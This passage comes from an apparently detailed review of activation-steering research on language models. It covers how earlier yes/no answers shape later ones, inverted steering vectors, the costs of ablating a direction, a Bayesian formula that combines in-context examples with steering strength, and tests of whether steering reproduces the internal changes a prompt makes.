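In the chess example, adding (4, 0) to the No conversation is a step along $g$. It lowers the log-odds that chess is a sport by 1.8 and raises the log-odds that chess is a hobby by 1.2. The same vector has opposite effects because the later layers respond to it differently depending on the question that follows.

Armstrong measured this response directly by adding a step of fixed size along $g$ to the No conversation and recording how far the second answer moved. He averaged this movement over the first questions in the pairs to get the second question's read gain. Questions with higher read gain tended to have higher coupling in 19 of the 20 models tested, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.95. In Qwen3-32B, the correlation was only 0.12. How strongly the first answer wrote along $g$ hardly predicted the coupling (correlations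 of −0.14 to 0.29). In most models, the sign of the coupling therefore seems to depend mainly on the second question.

The step along $g$ is an intervention, but the link between read gain and coupling is a correlation across questions, so Armstrong calls it correlational evidence. Part of the link is expected because both measures use the same second question in the same conversation. A stricter test estimated each question's read gain from its other pairs and used it to predict the coupling of the pair left out. The correlations were lower but still positive in every model, ranging from 0.17 to 0.71.

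This may explain some of the wrong-way effects that Braun and colleagues linked to inconsistent training differences. Armstrong's results suggest that even a direction shared by different questions can have opposite effects on them. Nobody has yet tested whether read gain predicts which of Braun and colleagues' questions move the wrong way.

A reversed effect can also be consistent across inputs. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied three models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and five concepts, including corrigibility (roughly, a model's willingness to accept correction). They computed a difference-in-means vector from each attention head's output. Some of these vectors clearly separated text that showed the concept from text that didn't, but adding them made the model show the concept less.

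Torop and colleagues found that adding an ordinary vector moved the outputs of later heads that also represented the concept toward their values for text with the concept. Adding an inverted vector moved them toward their values for text without it, even before the model had written anything. They used this difference to decide which vectors to flip, which improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. Their reversals belong to particular heads and hold on average over inputs, whereas Armstrong's vary from question to question. In both studies, a direction can clearly indicate what the model has represented without indicating which way it will push the answer.

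### How training changes the sign

Armstrong compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions by measuring the share of questions with negative read gain, where a step along $g$ made Yes less likely.

| Base model | Negative before tuning | Negative after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 14% in Qwen3-4B, 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |

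In two of the base models, a step toward an earlier Yes raised the log-odds of a later Yes on every question. After tuning, the effect depended on the question. Both tuned models in the bottom row come from the same base model, so something in their later training must have produced the difference between 14% and 96%, although the experiment can't show what.

Three base models are too few to say how instruction tuning usually changes the sign. The share also varied between runs in some tuned models. In Gemma-2-9B, it averaged 33% with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, so the choice of entities and layers could change the result substantially. Armstrong didn't measure read gain in the 70B and 72B models, which he ran with weights compressed to four bits. Compression raised the share in Qwen3-14B from 59% to 76%.

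### How the system prompt changes the sign

Besides the survey prompt, Armstrong gave six models a prompt that calls the model a helpful assistant and one that keeps the survey but asks whether a statement is True or False.

| Model | Positive pairs: survey, Yes/No | Positive pairs: survey, True/False | Positive pairs: assistant, Yes/No | Correlation of head scores, survey and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
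| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 12% | 18% | 81% | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44% | 46% | 62% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 26% | 33% | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56% | 35% | 59% | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-27B (4-bit) | 47% | 47% | 49% | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 48% | 33% | 46% | 0.81 |

In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an earlier Yes lowers the log-odds of a later Yes in most pairs under the survey prompt, but raises them in most pairs under the assistant prompt. Changing the answer words had little effect on this model, so the reversal seems to come from the role in the prompt.

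The same attention heads take part in the reversal. Armstrong took the ten most important heads under the survey prompt and patched them under the assistant prompt. In the other five models, they still carried 52% to 88% of the coupling. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, they carried −70%, meaning their effect opposed the new overall effect.

The similarity of two questions' directions still predicted their coupling under the assistant prompt, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.54 under the survey prompt. This supports the idea that the direction the first answer writes stays fairly stable between prompts, while the way the model reads it changes. The support is indirect because two sets of vectors can have similar relationships among themselves and still point in different directions. Edits at the single chosen layer also gave inconsistent results under the assistant prompt. Adding the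 commitment direction carried 41% of the coupling on average, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points between runs.

The reversal may help explain why one of Kang's order effects in this model changed so much when the prompt asked for a survey respondent's answers.

### What removing the direction costs

The band ablation applies to every token the model processes, so it could also worsen the model's predictions on text unrelated to earlier answers. Armstrong measured this damage using perplexity on Wikipedia passages. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text. A model that splits its probability equally among ten tokens has a perplexity of 10.

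Perplexity rose by no more than 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models. It rose by 15% in Qwen3-0.6B, 44% in Qwen3-4B, 81% in Qwen3-32B and 86% in Qwen3-1.7B. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose to 15.4 times its original level, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 23 percentage points.

Most of the damage came from ablating $g$ at the first token of the text. Many models direct much of their attention to this token, whatever it is, and store a few extremely large activations there, a pattern called an attention sink. When Armstrong ablated $g$ everywhere except the first token, perplexity rose by 1.3% or less in 18 models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B. The ablation still removed at least 86% of the coupling.

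A rule based on size alone worked less well. When Armstrong spared every position whose activation was more than ten times as long as the median, perplexity was still 2.6 times its normal level in Gemma-2-27B and 1.21 times in Qwen3-1.7B. Across models, the damage was almost uncorrelated with how much the ablation changed the first token (0.01). It correlated more strongly with how closely $g$ lined up with the direction along which activations on ordinary text vary most (0.73). Ablating a direction close to that one removes something the model uses for much more than yes/no answers.

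Armstrong also tried weaker ablation. At half strength, the edit moves the activation half of the way to the average at each layer of the band. Half of the difference from the average therefore remains after one layer, a quarter after two and an eighth after three, if nothing writes it back. In the 17 models tested, half strength over the full band left at most 28% of the coupling. It still caused much of the damage, raising perplexity in Qwen3-32B by 49%, so sparing the first token is a much better remedy than weakening the edit.

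### A general disposition to say yes or no

Low perplexity doesn't show that the ablation leaves yes/no answers unchanged. A question asked on its own has no earlier answer to influence it, so an edit that removed only self-commitment would not change its answer. Even with the first token spared, the ablation changed standalone answers in some models. At least 90% of these answers kept their sign in 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but only 78% did in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 66% in Qwen3-4B and 60% in Qwen3-1.7B.

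About half of the signs would stay the same by chance. The changes were also large relative to the original answers. The average change in log-odds was 10.8 for Qwen3-4B and 8.6 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with median commitments of 13.0 and 8.8. General damage to the models is an unlikely cause, because their perplexity rose by only 1.3% and 0.3%, respectively, and their MMLU accuracy rose slightly.

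Armstrong concludes that $g$ carries part of a model's general disposition to answer yes or no. This would make sense because the commitment direction comes from comparing activations after Yes with activations after No, so it can encode the word itself, as an unbalanced steering vector can. The ablation acts at every position, including the one where the model is about to reply. If a question moves the activation there far from its ordinary average along $g$, the ablation removes that lean toward yes or no along with any influence from an earlier turn.

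However, a shared direction doesn't have to shift all answers the same way, and the read gains varied by model. In Qwen3-0.6B, a step along $g$ raised Yes on every question, which is close to the general yes-shift described in the previous section. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it lowered Yes on 96% of questions. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised Yes on about half the questions and lowered it on the rest.

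The share of answers that keep their sign also leaves out changes that don't flip the sign. Even in the models where most answers kept their sign, the log-odds of standalone answers moved by 0.2 to 5.6 on average. The coupling may be useful in some tasks, since a model should take account of what it has already said, but Armstrong did not test any tasks that require consistency across turns.

### Answers that the model did not choose

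Armstrong wrote both first answers into the conversation, although a model with a firm opinion would almost never have given one of them. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, suggest this could matter. They measured entropy, which is lower when a model concentrates its probability on fewer next tokens. Each of the five instruction-tuned models they compared had lower entropy when it read its own replies than when it read replies by the other four. The gap was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats in models of around 70 billion parameters and close to zero at around 2 billion.

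They traced part of the effect to a representation of surprise, meaning how unlikely the model had predicted the latest token to be. Moving Llama-3.1-70B's activations toward their values for more surprising tokens raised the entropy of its next-token predictions. An unexpected word in the model's turn can therefore make it less certain about what comes next.

An unexpected answer could produce coupling between unrelated questions by making the model less certain. Suppose a model would naturally answer No to both questions, and its log-odds of Yes on the second are −8 after the expected No. If an unexpected Yes makes it less certain, the log-odds might rise to −6. The coupling would be +2 even though the first answer was no reason to change the second. If the model would firmly answer Yes to the second question, the same loss of certainty would make the coupling negative.

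Surprise is unlikely to explain all of Armstrong's results. It would push firm answers toward zero, but it wouldn't by itself explain why changing the system prompt reverses the sign in most pairs. Asvin G. and Lindsey also studied longer replies, and a single unexpected Yes may have a smaller effect. The simplest way to check would be to use first questions on which the model is nearly undecided. Repeated sampling would then produce both Yes and No, and neither would be a surprise. Questions with graded answers, such as a rating from one to five, would test whether the direction encodes a degree of agreement or only the choice between two words.

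## Examples in the prompt and steering as additions to the same log-odds

A model reads its earlier Yes as part of the text, and that Yes also acts through a direction that an experimenter can add or remove. Text and steering vectors might therefore change answers by the same rule. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for prompts made of examples.

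In this account, a model has a degree of belief in a hidden concept, such as a persona it could play. In-context examples supply evidence for the concept, while a steering vector changes the prior, which is the concept's probability before any evidence.

### Deriving the formula

For a persona and its opposite, Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{persona}\mid x)}{P(\text{opposite}\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{opposite})} + \ln\frac{P(x\mid\text{persona})}{P(x\mid\text{opposite})}$$

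where $x$ is the prompt. The first term on the right is the log-odds of the prior. The second is the evidence, which measures how much better the persona explains the examples than its opposite does.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that every example whose answer contradicts a hypothesis counts against it by the same amount. All the examples in their persona prompts fit the persona, so the evidence should grow in proportion to their number, $N$. In practice, language models gain less from each further example. Their loss on the $n$th example, a measure of how badly they predicted its answer, falls toward a floor roughly in proportion to $1/n^{\alpha}$. Adding up the part above the floor gives

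$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^{\alpha}} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $A$ sets the size of the loss and $\gamma$ stands for $A/(1-\alpha)$. The derivation comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), where $N$ counts training updates instead of examples. Bayes' rule doesn't require this slowdown. If the examples are independent, an ideal observer gives the hundredth as much weight as the first.

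For steering, the account assumes that a linear classifier could read the log-odds of the persona from the residual stream $h$, as $w \cdot h$ plus a constant. Adding a steering vector $v$ at strength $m$ then adds $m\,(w \cdot v)$ to the log-odds. This amount doesn't depend on the prompt, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change in the prior. Putting the parts together gives

$$L = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

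- $L$ is the log-odds of the answer that fits the persona.
- $m$ is the steering strength, and $a$ is the amount that one unit of strength adds.
- $b$ is the log-odds with no steering and no examples.
- $N$ is the number of examples, and $\gamma$ is the amount that the first one adds.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later examples lose value. At zero, they all count equally.

The logistic function turns $L$ into a probability, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as either $m$ or $N^{1-\alpha}$ increases. (One intermediate equation in the paper has a stray minus sign, which would make the examples count against the persona. The final equation has the right sign.)

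In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) had already fitted a Bayesian formula for in-context examples to GPT-2 models of several sizes. The formula was as accurate as existing scaling laws. Bigelow and colleagues' main addition is the steering term.

### Where the answer tips

Setting $L$ to zero gives the number of examples at which the two answers are equally likely:

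$$N^{*} = \left(-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Take the invented values $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The log-odds are then $m - 4 + \sqrt{N}$. Probabilities are in brackets:

| Examples | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 (0.02) | −3 (0.05) | −2 (0.12) |
| 4 | −2 (0.12) | −1 (0.27) | 0 (0.50) |
| 9 | −1 (0.27) | 0 (0.50) | +1 (0.73) |
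| 16 | 0 (0.50) | +1 (0.73) | +2 (0.88) |
| 25 | +1 (0.73) | +2 (0.88) | +3 (0.95) |

The answer switches at 16 examples without steering, nine at strength 1 and four at strength 2. The first unit of strength replaces seven examples and the second only five, because earlier examples shift the log-odds more than later ones. A strength of −1 works against the persona and raises the switching point to 25 examples.

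When the log-odds are near zero, a small change can look like a sudden switch. Without steering, the log-odds are −0.13 with 15 examples and +0.12 with 17. If a program always prints the more likely answer, those two extra examples change the printed answer, although they add only 0.25 to the log-odds.

The probabilities can also change abruptly. If $a$, $b$ and $\gamma$ are all ten times as large, the tipping points stay the same but the curve becomes much steeper. Going from 12 examples to 20 then raises the probability from 0.005 to 0.99, instead of from 0.37 to 0.62. At 16 examples, changing the strength from −0.5 to +0.5 would produce the same rise. The log-odds still change smoothly, so an abrupt change in probability doesn't require an abrupt change inside the model.

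### The test on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas from the same collection of datasets that Tan and colleagues used. One persona believes that life has no meaning, and another subscribes to moral nihilism. Each persona's dataset has 1,000 questions that ask whether the model would make a given statement. The persona would answer Yes to half and No to the rest.

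The prompts contained between 0 and 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered as the persona would. For each number of examples, Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences, each with a random final question, and averaged the probability of the answer that fits the persona. They repeated this with difference-in-means vectors at 29 strengths, which gave 725 averages per persona. They then fitted the formula's four numbers to these averages, each time leaving out about three neighbouring strengths and predicting the results for them.

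| Model | Correlation with held-out probabilities | Correlation for the tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The formula did equally well on Llama-3.1-70B (a correlation of 0.98), which needed only a few examples to take on a persona. It also worked on a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96). The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model readily shows without any examples, such as an interest in science.

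Four numbers describe 725 averages well, but the test is easier than it seems. Most of the held-out steering strengths lie between strengths used for fitting. The test never holds out a number of examples or a whole persona, so it doesn't show that values fitted to one persona would work for another. The probabilities also range from near zero to near one, so many formulas that rise with both steering strength and number of examples would correlate well with them.

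The fit is also a weak test at large log-odds, because predicting +6 when the true value is +12 is an error of only 0.0025 in probability. A stricter test would plot the log-odds against $N^{1-\alpha}$ at each steering strength. If the effects of steering and examples add, the lines should be parallel.

### The persona and the word Yes

The random examples contain about as many Yes answers as No answers, so a model can't match the persona by repeating the more common answer. Bigelow and colleagues therefore measured control of the model's persona more than control of how often it says a particular word.

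Having equal numbers of questions where the persona answers Yes and No also reduces, but does not eliminate, the effect a general shift toward Yes could have. Suppose the log-odds of the persona's answer are −4 on every question, and a vector only adds 2 to the log-odds of Yes. The log-odds of the persona's answer rise to −2 where that answer is Yes and fall to −6 where it is No. The average probability of the persona's answer rises from 0.018 to 0.061, which could be mistaken for a weak persona effect.

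But a pure yes-shift could never take this average past 0.5, because it gets half of the questions wrong as it gets the other half right. Reversing the vector would raise the average by the same amount. In the experiment, the average went well past 0.5 and reversed vectors made the persona's answers less likely, so the vectors must have contained some information about the persona. They may still have pushed the model harder toward Yes than toward No, as Tan and colleagues found with balanced data, but an average over both halves would not show this.

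### When the push is too strong

The formula holds only for a limited range of steering strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering's effect on the log-odds was close to linear between −1 and 1. The S-shaped curve held between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two about meaninglessness and nihilism. At larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer drifted back towards 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt.

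Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain both why steering has a linear effect over some range and why that range ends. In their simplified model, steering adds $m\,M(z)$ to the logit of each token $z$, where $M(z)$ is the token's average log probability in contexts that show the concept minus its average in contexts that don't. The log-odds between any two tokens therefore change linearly with $m$.

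The probability of a single token usually rises and then falls, because another token gains even faster. In an invented example, Yes and No start with equal logits and "Absolutely" starts 4 below them. Each unit of strength adds 1 to the logit of Yes, subtracts 1 from that of No and adds 3 to that of "Absolutely":

| Strength | Probability of Yes | Probability of No | Probability of "Absolutely" | Log-odds of Yes |
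|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 | +2 |
| 2 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.495 | +4 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.0003 | 0.881 | +6 |

The log-odds of Yes over No keep rising even as the model stops answering Yes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probabilities of many tokens in real language models rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. When they judged whole replies instead, the share that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve.

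They also showed that, for small strengths, the loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength. Doubling a small strength would therefore double the shift in log-odds but make this loss about four times as large.

In a real transformer, a very large vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream. The final rescaling then leaves only the vector's direction, so the model gives the same output whatever the prompt is. This could explain why Bigelow and colleagues' averages returned to 0.5. If a model said Yes with probability 0.9 to every question, it would match the persona with probability 0.9 on the half where the persona's answer is Yes and 0.1 on the half where it is No. The average would be exactly 0.5, even though the model strongly favored Yes on every question.

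### Layers and models that don't respond

Bigelow and colleagues had to find a layer where steering worked before they could fit the formula. They tried every second layer, and one was consistently the most effective in each of three models: layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen-2.5-7B and layer 20 in Gemma-2-9B. Steering at most other layers had no clear effect. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect on the answers at all.

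The formula can describe these failures by setting $a$ to zero, but it doesn't predict them. The model may not represent the persona along a single direction, or the difference in means may miss the direction it uses. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion about its hard-to-steer behaviours, which come from the same collection of datasets.

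The formula also treats a concept as having only one opposite, and assumes that the directions for different concepts are almost at right angles. This is too simple for related concepts. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had a model rate a story for happiness, sadness and four other emotions after each sentence. The ratings followed a path through a space with few dimensions, where similar emotions lay close together. Steering toward one emotion shifted the whole path, and the layout of the space predicted the effects. Steering a model toward happiness should therefore change its ratings of other emotions too.

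### What the averages leave out

Bigelow and colleagues report that their formula fits averages better than individual results. This matters for controlling the answer to one particular question. Suppose the model switches its answer abruptly at four examples for half of the questions and at 36 for the other half. The average then stays near 0.5 between those two points, so a tipping point fitted to the average could fall at a number of examples where the model doesn't change its answer to any question.

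Using a single value of $a$ also assumes that steering pushes every question equally far in the same direction. Tan and colleagues found that the questions in some hard-to-steer datasets formed two clusters, and that steering sometimes moved one of them opposite to the intended direction. Armstrong's results also suggest that a shared steering direction can raise the log-odds on one question and lower them on another. A prediction for a single question would therefore need values of $a$ and $b$ specific to that question.

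### How literally to take the Bayesian account

The formula can predict answers well even if the model isn't doing Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a condition that any Bayesian learner must meet when the order of the examples carries no information. The learner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it would make after seeing one more outcome, weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is.

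Suppose a model gives Yes a probability of 0.6. If its prediction would rise to 0.7 after a Yes and fall to 0.45 after a No, the average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, as it should be. If the two values were 0.8 and 0.5, the average would be 0.68, and the model's own probabilities would imply an upward drift before it saw any new evidence. Falck and colleagues found violations of this condition in language models, and the models' uncertainty didn't shrink with more data as Bayesian learning requires. *From Drift to Coherence*, a 2026 conference paper, found similar drift in ordinary multiple-choice questions when a model answered the same question repeatedly.

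A second difficulty is that two prompts can produce the same answer now but respond differently to later evidence. The formula itself implies a small difference in response. In the worked example, 16 examples without steering and nine examples at strength 1 both give log-odds of zero. Nine more examples raise the first to +1.00 and the second to +1.24, because each new example counts for more when there are fewer before it.

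In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences. They showed models a record of coin tosses and built a steering vector from the difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. They added the vector only once, at the last few positions of a record, and then gave the model sixteen new tosses.

After the new evidence, at most 12% of the vector's effect on the prediction remained in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 42% of the effect of a real difference in the record. In Qwen3-8B, the shares were at most 24% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length left the effect in place, so the new evidence caused the drop. But in Qwen3.8-27B, when the researchers added the vector at sixteen positions, 40% of its effect remained, compared with 29% for a real difference in the record.

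These results are compatible with those of Bigelow and colleagues, who keep adding the vector while the model reads the examples. But they limit the sense in which a steering vector is a "prior". A Bayesian prior continues to affect the conclusion as evidence arrives, whereas in the two smaller models, the effect of a steering vector lasted only while the experimenter kept adding it.

The amount of evidence in a prompt also depends on more than the number of examples. Across nine models, Li and colleagues found that a written-out record of 64 tosses carried as much weight as 20 to 53 new tosses, while a summary of the same counts carried as much as 9 to 151. When they asked for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses, no model revised a probability it had been instructed to assume. Such an instruction works more like a fixed constraint than a number of examples. However, the study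 tested estimates about coins rather than yes/no answers about a persona.

### What a shared formula implies about the mechanism

If the formula holds, a user can replace some examples with stronger steering, or the reverse, without knowing how either works inside the model. But examples and steering may still change different things there. A transformer adds up its components' contributions to the logits, so the effects of two unrelated mechanisms could also add up in log-odds.

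The formula can't confirm that steering changes a prior, either, because a vector that supplied a fixed amount of extra evidence would give the same equation. Comparing tipping points at several steering strengths could rule out one alternative, in which a unit of steering acts like a fixed number of additional examples. If that number were seven, the log-odds in the worked example would be $-4 + \sqrt{N + 7m}$, and the tipping points would be 16, 9 and 2 instead of 16, 9 and 4.

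The effects of text and steering on the log-odds aren't always additive. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, the document about introspection and the steering vector together raised the log-odds of Yes by far more than the sum of their separate effects. The document wasn't a list of examples, the kind of prompt Bigelow and colleagues tested, but the result shows that their formula doesn't hold for all prompts.

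Bigelow and colleagues' own test also gives little support for a shared mechanism. They built new steering vectors from questions preceded by up to 128 examples. Adding a single example sharply changed the vector's direction from that of the one built without examples. When they rescaled the new vectors to the original's length, the new vectors had a weaker effect than the original, although the effect grew slightly with the number of examples.

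This is surprising if examples simply strengthen the persona's direction, but it doesn't rule that out. If the same examples precede both the Yes and the No in each pair, the subtraction cancels much of what they added to the activations. Researchers have to compare the activations with and without the examples directly to find out whether examples and steering change the model in the same way.

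## Whether steering recreates the internal change that a prompt makes

A prompt changes the residual stream at every layer, and an experimenter can measure the change by running the model with and without the prompt. A steering vector that produces the same answer as the prompt may also produce the same internal change. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, call this the correspondence hypothesis.

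Let $h^0$ be the activation without the prompt and $h^P$ the activation with it, at the same layer and position. The natural change is $\delta = h^P - h^0$, and its length is the natural scale. If the hypothesis is right, $h^0 + c\,v$ should be close to $h^P$, which leads to two predictions:

- **Transplant:** pasting $h^P$ into the run without the prompt should produce the prompted answer.
- **Natural scale:** the vector should still work when $c\,v$ is as long as $\delta$.

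Failing only the second test wouldn't settle whether steering recreates the natural change. Suppose the natural change is (1, 0), the vector is (1, 50), and later layers use only the first number. The vector contains the change that matters, but shrinking it to natural length divides that change by about 50. The transplant would still work, so a vector like this wouldn't fail both tests.

### An exact match is almost impossible

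Steering almost certainly doesn't recreate a prompt's activations exactly. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) shows that the activations prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space, because a model can read only a finite number of prompts up to a given length. Under mild assumptions about the network, the paper proves that adding a vector to one of these activations has zero probability of producing another exactly, even with a difference-in-means vector. An experimenter could choose a vector that matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the activations would almost certainly differ at the next.

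The theorem doesn't rule out a close match between steered and prompted activations. A steered activation a millionth of a unit from a prompted one would still count as unreachable, although the model would process the two almost identically. For controlling an answer, the steered activation only has to be close enough to the prompted one to have the same effect, and testing that requires an experiment.

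### Transplanting the prompted activation

Shih and colleagues gave models ten worked examples of a task, followed by a new word to convert. The correct version paired "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato". The shuffled version paired the same Spanish words with the wrong English ones, so the examples no longer showed the task.

They steered with function vectors, which come from the outputs of a few attention heads. They found the heads whose outputs most improved the answer when pasted into a shuffled prompt, then averaged those heads' outputs over 45 correct prompts. They studied one task in each of two models, changing verbs from present to past in one and translating from English to Spanish in the other. Neither task involved answering yes/no questions. They chose each task, layer and strength because steering worked well with them.

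On 64 new shuffled prompts per model, they measured the log-odds of the right answer against another answer from the same task. Their reference edit replaced the activation at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at every layer from the steering layer onward. This raised the log-odds by 4.41 in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama. It was almost bound to work, because the last replacement fixes the model's prediction for the first token of the answer. The other edits changed only one layer:

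| Edit at the last token | Qwen2.5-7B, present to past | Llama-3.1-8B, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: prompted activation at all later layers | 1 | 1 |
| Prompted activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at natural scale | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full size | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Natural change, enlarged to the same size | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.67 | −0.03 |
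| Random vector, same size | 0.18 | −0.32 |

The transplant and the natural-scale vector had almost no effect. The full-size vectors raised the log-odds by about 2.4 in Qwen and 2.2 in Llama, but they were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change.

These lengths alone show that the steered activations were far from the prompted ones at the steering layer. In Qwen, the unsteered activation is one natural change away from its target, so a step 77 times as long would overshoot it by 76 natural changes, even in exactly the right direction.

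The bottom rows of the table show whether the vector's direction mattered as well as its size. In Llama, only the right function vector clearly helped, but in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well as the right one. This may be partly because the wrong answer was another word from the same task. If the model had to turn "walk" into "walked", for example, the wrong answer might be "jumped". Any vector that made the model stay with the verb in the question would then help, even if it had nothing to do with the past tense.

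### The layer and the rest of the prompt

The transplant may have failed because Shih and colleagues tried it too early in the network. They added the vectors after the seventh layer in Qwen and the eighth in Llama, but built them from heads in later layers (16 to 18 in Qwen and 13 in Llama). With the correct prompt, these heads bring information about the task to the last token. Before those layers, the correct prompt may have changed the activations at that token very little, which would explain both the small natural change and the failed transplant.

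The examples in the rest of the prompt also remained shuffled, so later heads could read the wrong pairs after the transplant and undo the edit. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't rule out a task state at another layer or position, or one spread over several activations. The result does show that steering can succeed at a layer without reproducing the prompted activation there.

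The steered model might still reach something like the prompted state in later layers. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had already turned the vector into a lasting state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. Instead, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect in all 14 cases unless it came at block 22 or later in Qwen, or block 18 or later in Llama. However, subtracting such a long vector pushes the model strongly in the opposite direction, which could also have destroyed a state that had already formed.

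### Changing what the labels mean

A prompt and a steering vector may both make a model answer Yes but respond differently when Yes gets a new meaning. Suppose one prompt tells the model to answer Yes if chess is a sport and No if it isn't, and a second prompt reverses the two words. Let $g_1$ be the amount that a vector adds to the log-odds of Yes under the first prompt, and $g_2$ the amount under the second. Then

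$$S = \frac{g_1 - g_2}{2}, \qquad T = \frac{g_1 + g_2}{2}$$

where $S$ is the part of the effect that follows the meaning and $T$ is the part that stays with the word.

| Invented vector | $g_1$: Yes means sport | $g_2$: Yes means not a sport | $S$ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes chess seem like a sport | +2 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Favours the word Yes | +2 | +2 | 0 | 2 |

Shih and colleagues ran this test on tense and translation tasks with two arbitrary labels. They kept the task the same and changed which label stood for the correct answer. Without steering, Qwen followed the assigned meanings in 93.3% of pairs and Llama in 70.3%.

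Steering did not follow them. In Qwen, $S$ was −0.32 and $T$ was −1.09, so the vectors lowered the log-odds of the first label by 1.41 when it was correct and by 0.78 when it was wrong. In Llama, $S$ was −0.25 and $T$ was 0.23. $S$ would be positive if the vectors strengthened the correct answer, but steering moved both models slightly towards the wrong one. The result held when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs that the unsteered model answered correctly under both assignments, so Llama's weaker performance doesn't explain it.

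This is evidence that the vectors don't carry an abstract signal for the correct answer, but it doesn't prove that they favour particular words in ordinary use. Shih and colleagues built the vectors to make a model produce a converted word, so they may simply disturb the model when it has to choose a label instead. An experiment with Yes and No could avoid this problem by building and testing the vector in the same format.

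If a Yes vector behaved in the same way, it would be unreliable wherever the instructions change what Yes means. A system might ask "Should this message be blocked?" in one place and "Is this message safe?" in another. A prompt that explains what makes a message harmful could correctly shift the answers to these questions in opposite directions. Adding a Yes vector would make the system block more messages in the first case and allow more in the second.

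### An edit that later computation uses

Shih and colleagues also found a case where a single edit worked like a real change of state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle where a series of moves changes a position and a hidden bit (0 or 1). The position depends only on which moves occur, but the bit also depends on their order. The model learned to write out the position and the bit after every move.

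The researchers then edited the activation at the token for the current bit so that it represented the opposite value, while leaving the printed token unchanged. In a simplified version of the puzzle, suppose the printed bit is 1 and the edited activation represents 0. The model should now write 1 if the next move flips the bit and 0 if the move leaves it alone. An edit that just favoured one answer would produce the same digit after both moves.

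The model wrote the bit that followed from the edited value in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the answer accordingly. When the model wrote its own sequence of bits, the edit also carried through to the final answer in 72% and 85% of the cases that were correct up to that point. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B gave similar results on the one-step test (93% and 94%).

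The edit is very close to an ordinary steering vector. It adds the difference between the average activations for the two bit values, without scaling it up, and keeps only the part in a small subspace. Steering of this size at one token and one layer can therefore work. The edit had this effect only in models trained to write the intermediate states. A model trained on the same puzzles with only final answers performed at chance on the same test.

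A function vector on the same puzzle shows that different edits can produce similar answers. At eight times its original strength, it gave the desired next bit in 64.3% of new examples, compared with 80% for the state edit. But the vector was 2.19 times as long as the state edit, and the median cosine similarity between the two was 0.25. A researcher who looked only at the answers could easily have concluded that both edits changed the same state.

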